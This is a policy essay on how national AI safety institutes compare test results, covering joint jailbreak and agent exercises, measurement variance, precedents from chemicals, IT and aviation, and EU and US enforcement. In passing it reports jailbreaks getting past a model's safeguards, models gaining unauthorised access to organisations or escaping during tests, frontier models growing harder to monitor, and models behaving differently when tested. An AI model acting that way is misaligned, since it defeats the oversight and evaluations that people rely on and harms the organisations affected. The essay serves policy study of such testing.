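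In the second exercise, Singapore gave two models the same prompts in languages including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then graded them again. By the human grades, one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English.

Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether the computing environment mattered. In Japan's run, 63.7% of attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. In Singapore's run, at least one model handled only about half of the Japanese jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Both institutes would have warned about Japanese, but a regulator that tolerated success rates of up to 60% would have failed the model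 on Japan's figure and might have passed it on Singapore's. The comparison is loose because the models' results are anonymous, and Japan's figures seem to come from automated grading while Singapore's come from human grading.

The third exercise moved from chat to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In the part that Singapore led, agents received requests to commit fraud or had opportunities to leak private information. One model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. The teams ran each of the 156 tasks only once per model and language, so a score near 50% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction by chance. The teams also reported slightly different figures for results that should have been identical. For the first model in English, the French team reported a pass rate of 60% and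 the Canadian team 57.1%, perhaps because they treated ungradable tasks differently.

### Joint tests before release

All the named models in these exercises were already public. But in late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two unreleased models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published their findings in November and December.

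In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) counted the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration between the institutes and asked whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper that collaboration. The two institutes largely ran their own tests side by side and pooled the findings. Together they tested more than either could have alone, but this did not show whether one institute could reproduce the other's results.

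### Where different numbers come from

The choice of test mattered most in the hacking part of the third exercise, which Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran. They gave two models 79 challenges from the Intercode set and 40 from the harder Cybench set. With the standard instructions, the stronger model, Model E, solved about 67% of the Intercode challenges and 10% of the Cybench ones. If one country used Intercode and another used Cybench, their "hacking success rates" for this model could differ by more than fifty percentage points without either country making a mistake.

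Even with the same challenges, testers have to decide how to instruct the model and which tools to give it. Model F, the weaker one, dropped from about 56% to 51% on Intercode when testers asked it to reason step by step and showed it an example. But across all the data, Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool, because the models usually worked around a missing tool. The teams tried only two alternative prompts and two tool removals, so larger changes might have had more effect.

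Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's barely changed. The exercise's summary of key findings wrongly names Model F as the sensitive one. An institute that read only the summary would have tuned the wrong model, which is a good reason for institutes to exchange data as well as conclusions.

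A suitable computing budget also depends on the model. In 2025, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, but newer models make better use of large budgets. If states had written the 2.5-million-token limit into a treaty, testers would have had to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's simulated company after about 3% of the 73 million tokens it needed.

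Testers also differ in how hard they work to draw out a model's abilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the Network (now NAAIMES), recommends that testers improve their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another, because the prompts may otherwise work only on the questions used to improve them. As a rule of thumb, it sets aside 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. For a set the size of Cybench, that would leave eight to twelve challenges, too few for a precise result. An institute with only a small set of secret tasks therefore has to choose between tuning its prompts well and getting a statistically precise score.

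Grading can change a result even when the answers are identical. Japanese graders read 400 of one model's answers in the second exercise and judged 81 unacceptable. The AI grader caught 41 of these. An institute using human graders would have reported a failure rate of about 20%, and one using the AI grader about 10%. Agents were even harder to grade. In the third exercise, AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

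Human graders also disagree with each other. In the second exercise, French and English graders saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought they were detailed enough to use. Canada's team found that a prompt about pirating T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because his copyright had expired there in 2016, although it lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain. Testers may agree more easily on hacking, where a model either retrieves the protected file or doesn't, than on requests whose harm depends on national law.

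Testers must also decide how to combine repeated attempts. For about half of the Intercode challenges, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A model that solves a challenge three times in ten scores 30% if the tester averages the attempts and 100% if one success is enough. The second measure suits a regulator worried about attackers who keep trying.

Two institutes that enter the same model name may not be testing the same system. Hosting companies can run a model with compressed weights or a shorter memory, and a faulty setting can weaken it without anyone noticing. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record the model's version, the host and all settings. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This would catch many faults, but if every institute adjusts its set-up until its results match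 the developer's scores, their agreement is weaker evidence that those scores are right.

The second exercise shows how easily a model's identity can become unclear. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large but say both of their models have 20 to 30 billion parameters. That range fits the other model, Gemma 2, but Mistral Large 2, whose weights Mistral published in 2024, has 123 billion. Anyone repeating the exercise would have to ask whether the name or the parameter count was wrong.

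Finally, a test can be broken. The instructions for one Intercode challenge gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of the error. In another challenge, a model could not download a file that anyone with a web browser could get. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The faults probably lowered the scores, but they do not explain every failure, since more capable models might have worked around many of them. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

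### Disagreement by chance

Suppose two institutes each run the same model on the same hacking task ten times, with identical settings. One records three successes and the other six, for success rates of 30% and 60%. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so any true rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results.

If the true rate were 45%, for example, two institutes making ten attempts each would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. With an action threshold of 50%, one government could approve the model while the other delayed it, even though neither had made an error. The developer would prefer the result that led to approval and might accuse the other institute of bias.

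More attempts reduce this problem. If one institute recorded 30 successes in a hundred attempts and the other recorded 60, the intervals would be about 21% to 40% and 50% to 70%. These don't overlap, so the institutes would have good reason to look for a difference in their methods. But more attempts would not correct for a misnamed file, which would lower the score every time. An agreement between governments would therefore need a minimum number of attempts to limit the effect of chance and a shared record of settings to help find systematic errors.

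In the third exercise, repeating the same few tasks reduced uncertainty over the first five attempts, but running ten gained little more. After five attempts, an institute with money left would usually learn more by adding tasks, since a model may do well on one kind of network and badly on another.

### What the Network's members have agreed

The Network published its first list of agreed principles on 12 February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points. Evaluators should:

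- state the purpose of a test before they run it;
- describe their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the test;
- match the model's settings to that purpose;
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each test separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use;
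- consider different languages and cultures.

Most scientists would accept all eight, but two laboratories could follow every one and still get different results. The questions that members left open are closer to the ones a recognition agreement would have to settle. Members had not agreed how flexible a report template should be, what information evaluators should share, or how to test a whole AI system, with its filters and tools, rather than the model alone. They also had not agreed whether every test should start from an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm, without which two governments could agree on a score and still disagree about whether it matters.

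The guidance that followed in July is more specific, but it covers only automated tests of models, mainly question-and-answer tests. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A government deciding whether to delay a frontier model would want guidance on most of these. The AI Security Institute says the members plan to work on agents next.

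On 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers said they would start discussions with members of the Network and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on making AI risk assessment frameworks more comparable. The OECD is a sensible choice because it runs the oldest of three systems that show how governments come to rely on each other's tests.

### Chemical safety data

In the 1970s, American inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals for manufacturers, had fabricated results. The United States responded with rules on how laboratories must plan, record and check their work. The OECD developed an international version, called Good Laboratory Practice, and in 1981 made it the basis of its system for the Mutual Acceptance of Data.

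A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in several countries might have a laboratory test its toxicity to fish. The laboratory follows the OECD's guideline for that test and keeps records in line with Good Laboratory Practice. A national authority inspects the laboratory, and experts from other countries periodically examine the authority's inspection programme. If these requirements are met, regulators in every participating country must accept the data and cannot make the company repeat the test.

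Governments remain free to draw their own conclusions. Germany can ban a pesticide that Japan allows, even if both rely on the same fish study. The system has probably lasted because no government gives up its power to decide. Countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and Singapore, have joined, and in 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saves governments and industry about €309 million a year.

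### Security certificates for IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer describes what its product is supposed to protect against, a licensed laboratory tests that claim, and a national body issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other member countries recognise the certificate.

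Certificates come in seven levels, and until 2014 members recognised the first four. A level shows how thoroughly the laboratory checked the manufacturer's claims but indicates little about how demanding those claims were. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 under requirements written for well-managed users with no hostile intent, a condition that few office networks connected to the internet met. Laboratories in different countries also interpreted the standard differently, which made certificates for similar products hard to compare.

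The members narrowed the arrangement in 2014. They now recognise certificates only up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and manufacturers have written together for one type of product. Manufacturers can still obtain higher certificates, and some European countries recognised them among themselves, but other members need not accept them. A member may also refuse to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information.

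The members thus kept accepting one another's results for tests they had specified in detail, but stopped accepting them for deeper tests that depended more on the laboratory's judgment. Tests for dangerous capabilities resemble the deeper ones, because a skilled team may find an attack that another team misses, even if both use the same checklist. The exemption for classified information would also be hard to avoid in AI, since many governments care about these models largely because of national security.

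### Aircraft approval after the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on each other's decisions as well as their data. After the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing airliner, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues its own approval. Under an agreement in force since 2011, EASA can accept much of the FAA's work and concentrate on new or unusual features and points where European rules differ. The FAA does the same for Airbus airliners.

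EASA relied on the FAA's certification when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of that certification work. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and key FAA officials did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

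EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA. It then refused to rely on the FAA's approval of Boeing's changes. Its engineers reviewed the design more broadly, including parts of the flight controls beyond the faulty software, and its pilots flew their own tests. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. EASA followed ten weeks later with some conditions of its own. For example, it allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landings.

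In January 2021 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would be more involved in reviewing American designs and would assess safety-critical parts itself. EASA kept its agreement with the FAA and still accepts American findings on routine matters, which spares both sides years of repeated work.

A government that accepted foreign AI test results would need to know how much of the testing the foreign institute had done itself. If CAISSI passed a model based largely on the developer's own tests, and France then accepted CAISSI's result, France would in practice be trusting the developer. Because CAISSI does not discuss its tests publicly, this problem would be harder to spot than in aviation.

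### What AI testing has and what it lacks

| Condition | How the precedents meet it | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **A written method** | OECD test guidelines, protection profiles, airworthiness rules | Partly, for automated tests of models; not yet for agents or safeguards |
| **Outside checks on the testers** | Inspected laboratories and reviewed national authorities | None shared between countries; accreditation is only a proposal |
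| **A stable product** | A fixed chemical, software version or aircraft design | Possible to record, but models, filters and hosts change often |
| **Results that others can repeat** | Repeat tests or a second review | Possible for open-weight models; difficult for unreleased ones |
| **A full report for the receiving country** | Study data, certification reports, design documents | No general duty, and much is secret |
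| **A right to disagree** | National decisions, security exemptions, groundings | Yes, since no country has to accept another's result |

Some of the groundwork for relying on another country's AI test results already exists. Institutes in nine jurisdictions have followed shared instructions and compared their results in detail. Several use the same open-source testing software, and the institutes publish errors that a defensive agency might have hidden. The public repository planned under the Paris Call could store their test protocols. A model is also easier to copy than an aircraft, so with the developer's consent, a second institute can test exactly the same version, with its safeguards off if necessary.

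The most serious gap is that no one inspects the AI institutes that run the tests. In the chemical system, a German regulator can trust a laboratory in India without knowing its staff, because Indian inspectors visit the laboratory and foreign experts review the inspectors. AI institutes differ in budget and independence, so it is risky to treat their results as interchangeable without similar checks. The Network could start with voluntary visits, in which staff from two members watch a third run a test and publish a short report on its methods.

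Secrecy makes it hard to copy the system for chemical testing in full. Under that system, a regulator receives the whole study and can reach its own view. An intelligence agency that tested an AI model with classified questions about weapons design would probably send other countries only a verdict, and they would have to trust the agency far more than if they could see the data. Countries could start by accepting each other's results where secrecy matters less, such as in hacking tests on mock networks. An institute could share the records of those tests with other governments after removing any attack that would work on real systems.

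Governments could also accept results provisionally and check a sample. Suppose a British institute reports a 60% success rate from 200 attempts, and a Canadian institute repeats 50 of them. If both are measuring the same thing, the Canadian result should fall between about 45% and 75% in 95% of cases. If it were 30%, the two institutes would have reason to compare settings and transcripts before either government relied on the figure. The Canadian check would need a quarter as many attempts as a complete second evaluation and take much less of the developer's time.

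Even a perfect system of recognition would have a drawback, because repeated testing catches mistakes. If two institutes each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. If the second institute accepted the first's result instead of running its own test, the chance of missing the ability would be 20%. A second test helps less when both institutes use the same tasks and software, since they are then likely to miss the same things. For the few models near the frontier, a developer and several governments might reasonably share routine results and still want a second team, with its own methods, to look for the most dangerous abilities.

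## Legal powers that can follow a test

A government that accepts a test result, whether from its own institute or a foreign one, still needs legal power to act on it. It could publish the result, which would warn customers but leave the model on sale. It could require stronger safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or delay its release. Its most drastic options are to keep the model off the market or order its withdrawal. Fines mostly enforce these orders, because officials can seldom reach a foreign developer's servers.

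The right response depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If a closed model broke into a mock network in 30% of attempts, a regulator could let banks and security firms use it while the developer improved its filters. With an open-weight model, the regulator would have to act before release.

| Consequence | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Companies that follow the Code of Practice publish summaries of their safety documents if this helps to reduce risk | California requires large developers to publish reports |
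| **Required safeguards** | The Commission can request them | No general power, but Anthropic added a filter while its models were suspended |
| **Restricted customers** | The Commission can request a restriction | Export controls limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations in June 2026 |
| **Delay** | No waiting period | By agreement with the company |
| **Refusal of market access** | No approval system | No approval system |
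| **Withdrawal** | The Commission can request withdrawal or recall | Export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| **Fines** | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Its 2023 rules require many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, though these checks mainly cover political and other prohibited content.

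### From notification to a fine in the EU

The EU AI Act is the closest thing in force to a binding multilateral testing regime. An American company training a model for European customers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the compute threshold for systemic risk.

Under Article 55 of the Act, the company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and document the results. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Act's preamble, companies should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market. European law therefore requires testing before release, but the company may do the testing itself.

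A company can launch a model without anyone's approval. If it follows the Code of Practice, it sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on these models. The report is due by launch day, or up to 15 business days later if the company has good reason and sends an interim version first. Even if officials found a serious gap in the report the day it arrived, the model would probably already be on sale.

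The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Act does not require providers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release. The Commission usually starts by requesting documents under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or to the source code.

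After a bad result, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the company comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request new safeguards if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A company that refuses a request can be fined, as can one that denies access or supplies misleading information.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a start-up with almost no revenue could be fined €15 million. The 3% figure applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions fines of up to 7%, but those apply to other breaches of the Act, such as prohibited uses of AI.

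Fines may also come slowly. Under draft procedural rules from October, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer could replace its model several times before then, so a quick restriction on a dangerous model would be far more useful than a fine.

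### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, but signatories to the Code of Practice promise that their own staff will test each systemic-risk model and that, with two exceptions, qualified independent evaluators will test it too.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. If a developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of last year's model that scores lower on every relevant test, repeating the outside evaluation would probably teach it little. But the developer makes the comparison itself, using scores that may understate the model's capabilities because of weak elicitation.

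The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This rule is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the promise when many companies want tests at once. A company could also make itself more likely to qualify for the exception by offering evaluators low fees or strictly limiting what they can publish.

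If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, the Code requires it to reduce them before going ahead, and if necessary to hold back or withdraw the model. This resembles the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk, but the Commission can now ask for the evidence. A signatory that ignored the Code would also have to show that it had met the Act's duties some other way.

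Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Soares adds that Meta did not sign and that "X", meaning Elon Musk's xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains the terms on outside evaluators, so xAI has agreed to them. Meta is still bound by Article 55 but has not promised to use outside evaluators.

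### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably more reliable because his firm represents companies that the office supervises. One group of requests covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

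Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed at a summit in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies had briefed the Commission in July, but the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

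The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court may reject this reading, because a company whose model escapes has not chosen to supply it to anyone. Even if the official is right, the Commission would gain power over such a model only after the damage had started.

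*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves.

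By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, restriction or fine under its new powers over general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of whether the Commission is willing to use those powers. The Commission will also expect resistance from Washington. Soares reported that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

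### State laws and federal bills in America

Most American laws on frontier AI require companies to describe their tests but don't specify which tests they must run or what score would keep a model off the market.

| | Outside test before release | Outside audit | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | No | No | Yes |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | No | No | Yes |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | No | Annual, from 2028 | Yes |
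| **California, SB 813 (2025 version)** | Optional certification | Part of certification | To the certifier |
| **California, AB 1405 (2025 version)** | No | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | By auditors |
| **Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill** | Yes | No | To the government |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, which may be not at all. But a company that promises a particular test in its framework and then skips it can be fined up to $1 million. For a company with billions in revenue, that fine is a much weaker deterrent than the European maximum.

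New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's 2025 version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. The ban would have been one of the few American rules to attach a legal consequence directly to a dangerous model. The company would still have judged the risk first, and the state would probably have had to challenge that judgment after the launch.

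Illinois goes furthest among these states by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, but an audit may not coincide with a model's release. If auditors finished in January and the company launched a new model in March, the model could be on sale for ten months before the next audit. An auditor may also check a company's procedures without testing its models.

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify developers or their models. Certification would have been optional, but it would have helped a developer defend itself in court if someone sued over harm. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency that could receive complaints about them.

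The clearest proposal for compulsory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part. A company that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill does not set a score that a model must reach, so a developer whose model did badly could still argue that it was free to release it.

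By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring tests before release. Pending bills, including the FRONTIER Act, the bill for civilian control of testing, will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

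The US government has taken a frontier model off the market without a testing law. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government, the British institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

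Researchers at Amazon then got around some of those safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, though press reports often attribute the order to President Trump.

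Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not order Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

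The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department has used such letters fairly often for exports of chip-making equipment, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

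It is doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as an export, because customers receive answers but never the weights. The department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it the power to regulate remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, that foreign companies could copy a model by distillation, and finds a weakness in it. The rules don't treat releasing a program in machine-readable form to a foreigner in the United States as an export, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In addition, the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national.

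Lawfare was more favourable to the government and found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". No court settled the question. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned.

The two sides also disagree about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had every reason to play the problem down. An unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the reported problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.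 He referred questions about that work to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought that even a small chance of misuse was too high, but the government has not published the evaluation that would show whether they did.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed certain trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals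 of harmless programming requests.

### Whether voluntary testing already has force behind it

After the dispute, Anthropic expanded its testing commitments. It promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to help the evaluators. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), although no law required his approval for a release.

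Asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026). That is close to a threat, and it makes "voluntary" a misleading word for any American company that needs foreign customers.

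Anthropic had cooperated before the launch, however, and the government based the suspension on a finding that arrived afterwards, not on a refusal to be tested. Cooperation did not protect Anthropic and may not protect the next company, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Companies also had no published standard to meet. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI, which had just limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, objected to such arrangements becoming the "long-term default", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

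Export controls are also poorly suited to enforcing tests. They restrict who may receive a technology, so they would barely restrict a company that could verify its users and sold only to Americans. They give the United States no power over a Chinese or French developer's own model, and American export rules generally exempt software that its developer has already published. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish the technical characteristics that would make a model subject to export controls, so that developers would know before a launch which abilities required a licence.

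## Getting states to join and checking that they comply

The United States can use export controls against its own developers, and the European Union can restrict what foreign companies sell to Europeans. Neither measure lets an outside government examine a model that an American or Chinese company trains and uses only at home. The company's own government would have to consent, and neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' call of September 2026 or the Paris Call.

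### What Washington and Beijing want

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He wants each country to legislate for its own people. He had rejected global governance of AI in similar terms a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so the incidents of summer 2026 do not seem to have changed the administration's position. Trump gave reporters a blunter reason after President Xi Jinping's visit in September, saying "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

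The American alternative is a partnership called Pax Silica, which aims to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. At its June summit, a State Department official presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The United States could still cooperate on testing by comparing methods with other states, without accepting their authority. Kratsios objected to an international authority, but he also listed his government's tests with frontier laboratories among its achievements.

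China has spoken more favourably of international rules. Its foreign ministry supports the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, and on 14 September Chinese authorities published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that he wanted a "consensus-based" global framework soon. This position commits Beijing to little, because under a consensus rule China could block any inspection it disliked. China also hasn't offered foreign testers access to a Chinese model in any of these statements.

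Chinese officials also distrust the people who call for limits. In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development worldwide and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to People Matters' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would ask what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while the United States restricts its access to computing power. No one proposing joint testing has a good answer to that yet.

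Chinese developers have taken less of a public position than their government, and none signed the Paris Call. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that cover red-teaming. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, presents DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as part of an emerging agreement that AI safety matters. Neither amounts to accepting foreign tests before release. In September American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, an accusation China's commerce ministry called groundless. Companies in that dispute would hesitate to show unreleased models to testers from the other side.

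### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", partly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). At first only Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) considered significant. In September the White House announced both the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

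Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, and a joint review after each incident. It adapts this format from the agreement under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss encounters at sea.

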